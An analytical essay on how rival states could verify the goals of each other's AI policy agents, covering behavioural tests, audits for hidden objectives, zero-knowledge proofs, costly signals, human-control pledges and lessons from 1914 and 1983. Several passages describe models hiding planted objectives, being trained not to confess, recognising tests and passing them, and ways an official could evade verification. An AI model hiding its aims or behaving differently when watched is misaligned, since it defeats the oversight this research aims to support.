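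The two governments could test the agent together, on computers that both have inspected. To estimate the rival weight, λ, testers might offer the agent two deals. The first gives State B 10 and takes nothing from State A, while the second gives State B only 8 but takes 10 from State A. The agent scores the first deal at 10 and the second at 8 + 10λ, so it prefers the second if λ is above 0.2. The testers could narrow λ down further by changing the figures. Since an agent's rival weight can shift during a game, as Yao and colleagues found, the tests would also need to include provocations and deadlines.

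A facility for this would take time to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments would have to begin early. According to the report, the vast majority of the methods it covers needed years of research. Proofs have since improved faster than this assessment might suggest, but they do not reveal an agent's objective.

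An alignment audit is a search for aims that a developer did not intend or will not admit. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. State B would probably let State A do no more than question its agent.

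Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours in 56 models, trained the models not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Models that had learned the behaviour from specially written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confession made the audits harder. A government with something to hide could choose the combination that is hardest to audit, so State A should expect to do worse than the agent did on average.

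### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a benign agent always passes the test, and State A initially sees a 30 per cent chance that State B's agent is hostile. Out of 100 such agents, 30 would be hostile and 70 benign. If hostile agents pass 90 per cent of the time, 27 of them pass along with the 70 benign ones, so a pass lowers State A's estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent (27 of 97). If hostile agents pass 10 per cent of the time, only 3 pass along with the 70 benign ones, and a pass lowers the estimate to 4 per cent (3 of 73).

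In general, if a hostile agent passes with probability h, a pass changes the belief to

0.3h / (0.3h + 0.7)

State A therefore needs to know h. It can build hostile agents of its own and see how many pass, but State B's developers may be better at hiding an objective. If State A thinks h is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent, it should use the average, 50 per cent. If the agent then passes, State A's estimate of the chance that the agent is hostile falls to 18 per cent.

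Models' ability to recognise tests raises h. The models in Chupilkin's experiment became much less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested, but they were not hiding a hostile aim, so the result does not show how often a hostile agent would pass. A government that recognises a test can also show inspectors its best-behaved system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions this danger for checks on public AI services, but adds that recognising a test may be difficult.

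Repeating the weak test helps less when the same hostile agents pass every time. If nine out of ten hostile agents always recognise the test and pass it, State A's belief that the agent is hostile stays at 28 per cent after ten passes, whereas ten independent passes would lower it to 13 per cent.

Suppose 5 per cent of benign agents also fail. A failure on the strong test raises State A's belief that the agent is not benign to 89 per cent, which would justify a serious complaint. A failure on the weak test raises it only to 46 per cent, so if State A complained, it would start a diplomatic row over an agent that was more likely benign than not.

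### Whether another system decides

State B could show inspectors one agent and govern with another. The two governments could agree that every tariff order must carry a proof that the inspected agent produced it. A duty imposed without that proof would show that the inspected agent had not made the decision.

An official could get around this check by running the agent fifty times with slightly different briefings and publishing only the answer he liked. In Solberg's system, the random seed depends on a number from the other side, which stops the official from trying new seeds but not from rewriting the briefing. Song makes the related point that a proof shows that a provider has a valid calculation, but doesn't show which machine ran it.

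A complete record of the agent's traffic would expose the other forty-nine attempts. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to hash all the traffic. State A receives only the hashes. It can later pick some hashes and require State B to send the data behind them to a secure facility, which repeats the calculations and reports whether they match what State B declared. A splitter in the optical fibre lets State B see everything sent to State A, so State B can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The system is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

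The devices would cover only the data centres that State A knows about, and a ministry's agent does not need a data centre. Solberg, for example, ran a capable model on a single processor. Research on verification has mostly concerned much larger projects, such as the AI work that Baker and colleagues consider, which uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They expect power meters to miss small-scale use because it would fall within the margin of error. They also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be unreliable because so few people would have to know. Security features in chips and taps on networks might still work, but State B could buy a few chips that lack those features. It could also copy its agent onto another machine in minutes, which would make agents harder to count than missiles were in the Cold War.

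*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off AI hardware when inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure how it is being used. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous training, and few governments would accept such a rule just to let others check what a tariff agent is set to pursue.

Secret operations are even harder to check, because there is no published order to attach a proof to. If a secret attack disables the computers at one of State A's ports, State A has no order or proof to examine.

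### The people behind the agent

Calculation cannot show why State B's officials would want to keep the agent as it is, so inspectors could start with records such as the supplier's contract, the rules on who may change the instructions, and the log of decisions that officials overruled. A bonus for the supplier whenever the trade balance improves would be a warning sign. Pozniak and Sania recommend checking the process behind foreign-policy decisions as well as the outcomes, because outcomes may take years to appear and may have many causes.

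Inspectors could then interview officials and engineers separately and compare their answers with one another and with the records. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple methods with precedents, and consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. But the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be about 98 per cent with 200 people and 10 per cent with five. Secretly retraining a large model might involve hundreds of people, while one person could change a line of an agent's instructions.

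Even honest answers describe only State B's current motives, which a steel shortage or a new minister could change within a week. State B has few ways to show that its motives will last, other than making sacrifices that a hostile government would consider too great.

### Changes after the inspection

If State B attaches a proof to every decision, State A will notice a change of weights at once, but it won't know whether the new agent is worse. Suppliers also update models for ordinary reasons, such as closing a security hole. If an audit takes six weeks and the supplier releases a new version every month, State B will always be running an agent that nobody has finished auditing.

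Records of a model's extra training could shorten the next audit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that a supplier keep hashed records of this training, which customers can check by repeating selected blocks of it inside secure chips. Used between states, the same check would show that the declared data had produced the declared change, but someone would still have to judge whether the data was harmless.

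An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also change while its weights stay the same. Chan and colleagues point out that a certificate's claims about an agent's future behaviour may become less accurate the longer the agent operates, but they don't say when an issuer should revoke the certificate. For a tariff agent, a certificate that expires on a fixed date seems sensible, or earlier if the agent's tools or limits change.

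State B can also replace the agent and stop providing proofs. Inspection would then warn State A but not protect it, and the warning may come too late if the new agent acts quickly.

### What an inspection gives away

State B has good reasons to refuse all this. Its agent's instructions might reveal that State B will tolerate a duty of up to 15 per cent before it retaliates, and State A would then charge 15 per cent. If State A had the weights, it could rehearse a negotiation thousands of times against a copy of the agent and use the approach that won the largest concession. Diplomats have always studied their counterparts, but they have never been able to rehearse against a copy of one. Pozniak and Sania warn that counterparts can exploit weaknesses in models that governments use, and Chan and colleagues note that even an identification number can help attackers to identify a valuable agent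 and learn how to manipulate it.

The access that makes an audit informative also exposes State B the most. In Anthropic's exercise, the teams that found the hidden objective had access to the model's weights and training data.

Even a test that reveals only its result can hurt the state that passes it. In the game of Chicken described earlier, State A should yield if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that State B will stand firm. Suppose a hostile agent always stands firm, a benign one always yields, and State B's agent is benign. If State A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent is hostile, it yields. State B's agent yields too, and neither side loses anything. State B then lets State A run the strong test, the agent passes, and State A lowers its estimate to 4 per cent. State A now stands firm, so State B's agent yields alone and State B loses 1.

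Openness helps when each side wants to cooperate but fears exploitation, as with the programs that keep tariffs low after reading each other's code. A government would therefore like to show that its agent keeps agreements without showing how much the agent will concede. This is hard because a test of how an agent responds to pressure measures both. It may be safest to show a rival an agent that answers restraint with restraint and an attack with a limited response, since a rival that learns this has less to exploit.

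### Hidden proofs and neutral inspectors

Zero-knowledge proofs could let State B reveal its agent's test score and nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs about how well a model with hidden weights performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. Proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took roughly another half hour, but State B would have to do this only once per version. In principle, State A could use a similar method to send 1,000 crisis scenarios and learn only how many State B's agent had handled acceptably. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about a day and a half on one processor.

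The score would be genuine, but only as reliable as the test. An agent that recognised the test could get a perfect score, and the proof would still be valid. State A's experts would never see the answers, so they couldn't follow up an odd one. A proof can establish which option an agent chose in a scenario, but not that the agent isn't hostile, because nobody knows how to write that as an equation.

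A trusted third party, such as inspectors from a neutral state, could read the agent's instructions, audit its weights in a sealed building and announce only whether the agent was acceptable. The inspectors would be an attractive target for both states' spies, and might be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A government with a hostile agent might likewise be the most eager to get approval from a lenient inspector.

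In the strait, the two governments could also agree in advance to leave their ships to their agents for six months, with inspectors announcing a result only if both agents passed. Neither government could then take advantage of the other's mild agent, because its own would yield too. But this works only if no official or second system can take over the ships, and inspectors have little chance of confirming that.

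## What can reassure a rival when inspection is not enough

State A's inspectors may learn which model State B runs but not how State B will use it next year. State B can only make promises about future use, such as that its agent will not exploit a tariff truce. State B gives up nothing by making such a promise, and a government that plans to break it has as much reason to make it as one that plans to keep it.

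In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what could make a promise believable in a far more extreme case, where the United States develops very powerful AI well before anyone else and could then impose its will on every other state indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might still start a war to prevent it. An agent that sets steel duties does not threaten any state's survival, so only some of their argument applies to everyday policy.

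### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a believable promise. The first is a shift in power. A $10 billion penalty might deter a government today but seem trivial once AI has made its country much richer and stronger. The second is a change in intentions. Governments lose elections, and leaders may become more aggressive as they gain power, but models of signalling usually assume that a state's intentions stay fixed.

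The shift in power should matter much less for a tariff agent, because State B would still need trading partners after winning a dispute over steel. The change of intentions still applies fully, since trade ministers are replaced too.

A promise can help without being fully convincing. In the paper's formal model, the worried state loses c if it starts a preventive war and a larger amount, V, if it is exploited later. If it puts the chance of exploitation at p, its expected loss from waiting is pV, so it should start a war only if p is above c/V. With c = 40 and V = 100, the threshold is 40 per cent, so a promise that lowered the state's estimate from 45 to 35 per cent would prevent the war.

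Uncertainty also helps to reassure a rival, which may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it. If the rival thought each of these was 70 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of all three at about 34 per cent. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

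### Four kinds of cost

A costly signal is an act that others find credible because a state with different intentions would find it too costly. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of four kinds of cost. Suppose State B would gain 10 by breaking a promise to State A and attaches a cost of 12 to the promise. The table shows State B's payoffs.

| Kind of cost | Example | State B keeps the promise | State B breaks it |
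|---|---|---|---|
| None | A private assurance | 0 | 10 |
| Tying hands | A public pledge that is embarrassing to break | 0 | −2 |
| Sunk | Paying to build a joint testing centre | −12 | −2 |
| Installment | Paying for the centre's upkeep for ten years | −12 | −2 |
| Reducible | A deposit that State B recovers by keeping the promise | 0 | −2 |

State B bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its promise, so breaking the promise still leaves it better off by 10. With the public pledge or the deposit, keeping the promise leaves it better off by 2. But if a shift in power raised the gain for breaking the promise from 10 to 100, State B would do better to break it in every row.

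If the penalty for breaking the pledge is large enough, a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both make the pledge and keep it. State A could then relax without knowing what State B wants, which is an advantage when nobody can reliably inspect an agent's objective.

A sunk cost, by contrast, can reassure a rival only by revealing intentions, and it does so only if an honest government gains more from being believed than a dishonest one. Suppose a truce is worth 20 to a government that means to keep it and 5 to one that plans to break it after a month. Only the honest government would pay 8 in advance. Patell and Guest worry about a case in which the aggressive state gains more, because if it avoids a preventive war it goes on to dominate its rivals. It would therefore pay anything that a peaceful state would pay. They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to their case, but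 such costs could still be informative in ordinary trade, where honest dealing is profitable for years.

Tying hands requires someone to punish a broken promise. Voters may not mind if their leader deceives an adversary, especially if their country benefits. But Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that the fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. Foreign governments can also punish State B in later dealings, which should matter more to a country that exports steel than to one that dominates the world.

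A deposit avoids this weakness because State B has already handed over something valuable. In one version, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The parties would have to agree on how much to deposit and when to return it, since an aggressive government could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack. A very powerful state might also take its deposit back by force.

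Someone also has to decide whether a promise has been broken. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one participant complained, UN sanctions returned after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. A tariff truce could have a similar rule that restores the old duties. This would make State B's promise more believable, but it would also let State A end the truce with a false complaint.

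### Removing an option

State B could also make the harmful act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks a dangerous capability or that refuses to use it even when an official asks. Patell and Guest list several difficulties. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusal away. A model that refuses to attack might still help invent a weapon or build a successor that does not refuse. The rival would also have to be sure no secret system existed.

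The simplest version for a policy agent is to withhold access. An agent without credentials for the customs system cannot impose a duty, whatever its objective. This is a good safeguard against accidents, but it gives a rival only a weak guarantee because an official can grant the credentials in a minute.

How far a restriction can reassure a rival also depends on how much judgement it requires. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that can fire only after an attack with one that cannot work inside certain borders. The first weapon has to determine whether an attack has happened, and both its owner and the enemy may want to deceive it. When negotiating what counts as an attack, each side would also favour criteria that it secretly knew how to fake. The second weapon only needs to establish its location. Similarly, a rule that an agent may retaliate only against "unfair" trade depends on the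 agent's judgement, whereas a rule that it may never tax medicines depends on a list of goods.

### Sovereignty in a model specification

The United States has already promised to respect other states' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing this principle into the specifications of American models. To make the principle harder to drop, the government could set up a public procedure for changing the text, require monitoring and audits whenever someone removes the principle from a model, and let as few people as possible use a model without it.

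A rival would know from the published text what the developer had told its staff to aim for, and employees would have a standard to cite when reporting violations. If the developer deleted the clause, the rival could ask why. It could also buy access to the commercial version and test whether the model refused to plan an invasion.

A rival that read a model's published specification could not infer that the defence ministry used the same version, or that training had made the model obey the specification. Work on making models follow their specifications would also be weak evidence of a government's intentions, because developers want their models to do so anyway.

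The clause would be of limited use to a trade ministry's rival. Sovereignty plausibly rules out invading a country, but setting tariffs is a sovereign right. Sanctions and espionage fall in between, and two governments would probably disagree about whether the clause covers them. State A would learn more from a clause under which the agent does not count harm to other states as a benefit, although this would be just as hard to verify.

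### Limiting the damage an agent can do

If State A cannot find out what goals State B's agent is set to pursue, the two governments could instead agree on what any agent may do and how quickly it may act. The table lists four such measures.

| Measure | What a breach would look like | Could the rival see it? |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves certain decisions | The agent acts alone, or the official signs without reviewing | Seldom, unless an insider reports it |
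| Neither side retaliates for an agreed period | A duty or an attack takes effect too soon | At once for a duty, perhaps never for a secret attack |
| Each side lists the decisions that its agents make alone | An unlisted agent acts alone | Usually only after it causes trouble, if then |
| Each side reports accidents promptly | A government hides an accident or describes an attack as one | Only if an investigation shows what the government knew |

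Human approval of an AI agent's decisions is the most popular measure and among the hardest to check. A rival can see an official's signature on a tariff order but not whether the official thought about the decision. The rival's ambassador could ask the official to explain it in person the same day, and an official who had approved the order without reading it might struggle to do so. No similar check would work for a secret operation.

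An agreed delay is much easier to check, at least for tariffs. If two states agreed to wait 14 days before putting a retaliatory duty into force, customs offices and importers would notice a breach immediately. In the unstable version of Richardson's arms race model, 14-day rounds would lengthen the doubling time from about seven hours to more than three months.

A delay also weakens the reason to automate. An agent that picks a duty in one second has little advantage over an official who takes a week if neither duty can take effect for two weeks. In the earlier adoption game, a state that waited had a 20 per cent chance of gaining the upper hand over one that automated. If the delay raised this chance to 45 per cent, a state whose rival waited would earn 5.4 by automating and 6 by waiting, so it would do better to wait. A state that expected its rival to automate would still automate.

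A rival can sometimes easily see whether a state is keeping a promise that runs to a fixed date, as with China's suspended restrictions on mineral exports. In November 2025, after a trade agreement with the United States, China suspended several export controls for a year. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Beijing said it would keep its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January. The next day, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China. A Chinese spokesman called for talks and reserved the right to respond. If Beijing had ended the suspension early, American buyers would soon have found out.

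An agreed waiting period has drawbacks. Its end could act as a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's games when it faced one. The period also protects a state that strikes first, because the victim has to wait before retaliating. For cyberattacks, governments could let agents block intruders on their own networks at once and delay only actions on the rival's networks. Even then, a state could retaliate early and deny it.

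If State B gave notice of its automated systems, State A would know which of State B's actions might come from an agent. State B could list the types of decision it delegates to agents without revealing the limits that a rival might exploit. The US and Chinese militaries already meet to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air, most recently in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They could use these meetings to exchange lists of uncrewed ships that manoeuvre by themselves. But notice can also cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, others might conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities and speed up their own programmes.

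### The US–China incident channel

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

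China and the United States had already held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue. Holding it there could help with policy agents, because the officials who discuss AI accidents also negotiate tariffs.

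On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release. The governments then set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither appeared to have published an account of that round or a starting date for the channel.

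They also have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one on the Australian government portal would count under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one could leave State B to discover a small intrusion by itself and assume the worst.

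A government can report only the incidents it knows about, so Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The countries would probably also need technical staff to operate the channel. Otherwise, a warning might reach a diplomat who could not say whether the AI agent was still running.

It is harder to get the other side to believe the warning. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning would be more convincing if it included something the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and when it would stop. Suppose State B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the activity would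 stop at the stated time in 90 per cent of accidents but only 30 per cent of attacks, seeing it stop then should raise State B's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent.

The dialogue may be useful even if nobody reports an accident. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps states track a rival's changing intentions, because each meeting provides new evidence about the current government. That evidence is weak, since officials choose what to say, but a sudden refusal to meet would be informative.

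### What states have promised about human control

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. It covered only that decision, so it left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice leaders receive beforehand.

Wider declarations cover more uses of military AI but are not legally binding. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain. Earlier that year, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included a call for human control over nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, about a third of the governments present signed a declaration, but the United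 States and China did not. These texts address only military AI, so none of them would stop a trade ministry from letting an agent set tariffs.

The newest pledge came out of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. So far it rests on Bessent's description, as Beijing does not appear to have published its own version. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone's decision to change course, but the second would exclude it, along with many cyber operations.

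TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. An unsuccessful 2014 US bill, which Patell and Guest discuss, shows how such definitions can fail. It would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI agents could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

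### Whether a pledge of human control is empty

Critics can reasonably object that nobody can verify such a pledge. The same computer can wait for an official's approval or act alone, and the difference may be one setting that no satellite can photograph. The pledge is also most likely to fail in an emergency, when it matters most. A general who believes that a missile will arrive in eight minutes, or that an intruder will disable the power grid in ten seconds, may switch to automatic operation before considering the diplomatic consequences.

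A government's pledge not to hand nuclear decisions to AI agents is arguably believable without full inspection, because leaders are already reluctant to give up those decisions. But hostile governments share that reluctance, so the pledge reveals little about whether a government is hostile. The argument is also much weaker for smaller decisions.

A pledge can also change a government's own planning. If officials take it seriously, they will buy systems that wait for approval and train staff to use them, which makes it harder to drop the approval step at the last minute. An engineer told to remove that step will know that doing so breaks a public promise and may object or tell a journalist. This seems to be a real benefit mainly in countries where people can leak safely.

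Governments can also reduce the pressure to decide quickly, for example by making sure their nuclear forces would survive an attack. That pressure is harder to reduce when defending a power grid, because a state may lose the grid if it waits ten minutes. A state that pledged to require human approval for every defensive action on its own network would therefore probably break the pledge in the first serious attack.

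The speed of a response can also show that it was automated. If State B retaliates on State A's network two seconds after an intrusion, no official can have considered the case. State B could hide the automation by making its agent wait an hour, but it would then lose most of the advantage of automating. Two governments that cannot check whether a person made a decision could therefore agree on a minimum time before certain actions take effect. An agent might still make the decision, but officials on both sides would have time to stop the action.

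## How this compares with earlier rivalries between states

An agreed minimum time before acting would give officials the few extra days that some European leaders lacked at the end of July 1914. States have tied their responses to plans and machines before. To compare those cases with a rivalry between AI agents, it helps to ask what a government handed over to a plan or a machine, how fast events then moved, whether the rival could see the rule, whether leaders could stop it, and how each case ended.

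### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Most soldiers in the continental armies of 1914 were reservists with civilian jobs. To mobilise, a government had to call them up, arm them and take them to the frontier by rail. General staffs had planned the train timetables long in advance. In the first weeks of August, German military trains crossed one bridge over the Rhine about every ten minutes.

Germany's plan left the least room for delay. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia would need longer to assemble its army. The German staff therefore meant to send most of its troops west, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. Every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited shortened the head start the plan depended on.

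*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a forum in which historians and political scientists debate what followed the murder of Austria-Hungary's archduke. In late July, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia over the murder, and Russia backed Serbia. On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government secretly decided on steps that would let it mobilise faster later. The Germans found out, and on 28 July their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought the Russians were bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that they had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, he changed course, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day, and Germany declared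 war on 1 August.

Leaders could stop the plans, and twice they briefly did. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, but gave in to his ministers and generals the next afternoon. The generals had told him that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one if he later needed it. The Tsar's chief of staff said that once he had the new order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again.

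On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser read a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible. His staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment the year before. The Kaiser held back the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours, until London corrected the report. After the war, the general who had run the railway section published calculations to show that he could have moved more than half of the armies east within two weeks. If he was right, the Kaiser gave way because he could not check an expert's claim about the railways. A minister whose AI agent reports that no other response is feasible would be in a similar position.

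### Whether the timetables caused the war

Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, wrote that railway timetables had "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. The mobilization plans were meant to deter attack, but Taylor wrote that "the deterrent failed to deter", and he saw this failure as a lesson for the nuclear age.

Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that would normally have ended in agreement. By 31 July, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but he was too late. Trachtenberg objects that military preparations had also started the negotiation, since hardly anyone had thought about the terms of a settlement until war seemed close. The preparations convinced rivals that a state was serious, and they could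 do so only because they were dangerous.

Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, thinks the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. He believes Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because they expected Russia to be too strong to fight in a few years. Bethmann later admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris and, to a lesser degree, in St Petersburg. Jervis doubts that historians will ever settle the matter.

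Whether slower military plans could have prevented war in 1914 is disputed, and the answer depends on whether the leaders wanted a way out by the end of July. If Germany's leaders instead wanted a war while they could still win it, a two-week delay would only have postponed it to mid-August. Bethmann's telegram to Vienna is good evidence that at least one of them wavered. Similarly, an agreed waiting period for AI agents can only help governments that would prefer to stop.

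The plans also rested on a mistake about the value of speed. Van Evera (1984) writes that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. The German plan made sense only if a quick attack would work. People who want agents to answer a rival within seconds should have to show that responding so quickly matters, and it rarely does in a tariff dispute.

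### RYAN and the exercise of November 1983

The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and wanted warning of any other. Their RYAN programme, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, was meant to detect Western preparations for one with the help of computers. Soviet and allied intelligence services were to watch for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, museums moving their collections to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. The computers were to combine the services' reports faster than analysts could.

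Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* puts the final list at 292 indicators. If each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any week for an innocent reason, about 15 would appear in an ordinary week. A useful system would therefore have to weight each indicator and account for how often they appear together for harmless reasons, as they might during a military exercise.

An American intelligence review of 1990 also described a KGB model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Analysts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 percent and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The thresholds were set in advance, but a low score was supposed to prompt a warning to the leadership, not a launch.

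From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives the popular account that the exercise almost prompted a nuclear war. The main source for this account is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled telegrams suggesting that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. A 1990 review by a board that advised the president concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

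Miles and other historians, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass and Vojtech Mastny, dispute nearly all of this. In November 1983, RYAN was still a research project. The KGB had sent preliminary instructions to some of its foreign posts only that February, and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Other officials in the Soviet bloc were sceptical of it. One in Moscow noted that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and thought Soviet computers deserved no more trust. Miles also reports that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the East German security chief that the Americans were arming for war but did not intend to start one.

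Historians who use East European archives tend to find less danger than those who rely on Western ones, which counts in favour of Miles's view. But the KGB's archives remain mostly closed, and Moscow did not tell its allies everything. The safest conclusion is that the Soviet government was frightened and was building a machine to measure the threat it feared, but the machine was not ready in time to affect events.

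Western officials also acted with some care. The White House kept several senior figures out of the exercise so that it would look less like preparation for a real war. During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed that Warsaw Pact forces had raised their alert level, and he advised against raising the American level in return. In Richardson's terms, he set his side's reaction to zero for that round. An AI agent with authority to match a rival's alert level might have had no reason to hold back.

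AI would be much better than the computers of 1983 at finding patterns in 292 streams of reports. But it would still have no examples to learn from, because no state has ever prepared a nuclear first strike against a nuclear power.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were at their worst in years.

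Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new and had faults, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

A short calculation supports Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Suppose the chance of a real attack was one in 100,000 on any given night, and the satellites gave a false alarm one night in a thousand. Even if they never missed an attack, an alarm would be real only about 1 per cent of the time. But nobody in 1983 knew the actual figures, and somebody would have to supply them or let a model estimate them before an AI agent could make Petrov's decision.

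Petrov had evidence from outside the machine and some knowledge of how it failed, both of which subjects in automation-bias experiments usually lack. An official who approves an agent's proposals based on the agent's own summary has neither. The episode's importance is easy to overstate, though, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His superiors might also have distrusted the warning, and the radars would have given them further evidence before any missile could arrive.

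### Perimeter, the deterrent that nobody announced

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s, comes closest to handing a machine the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If an American strike killed the leadership, the system was to send up special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

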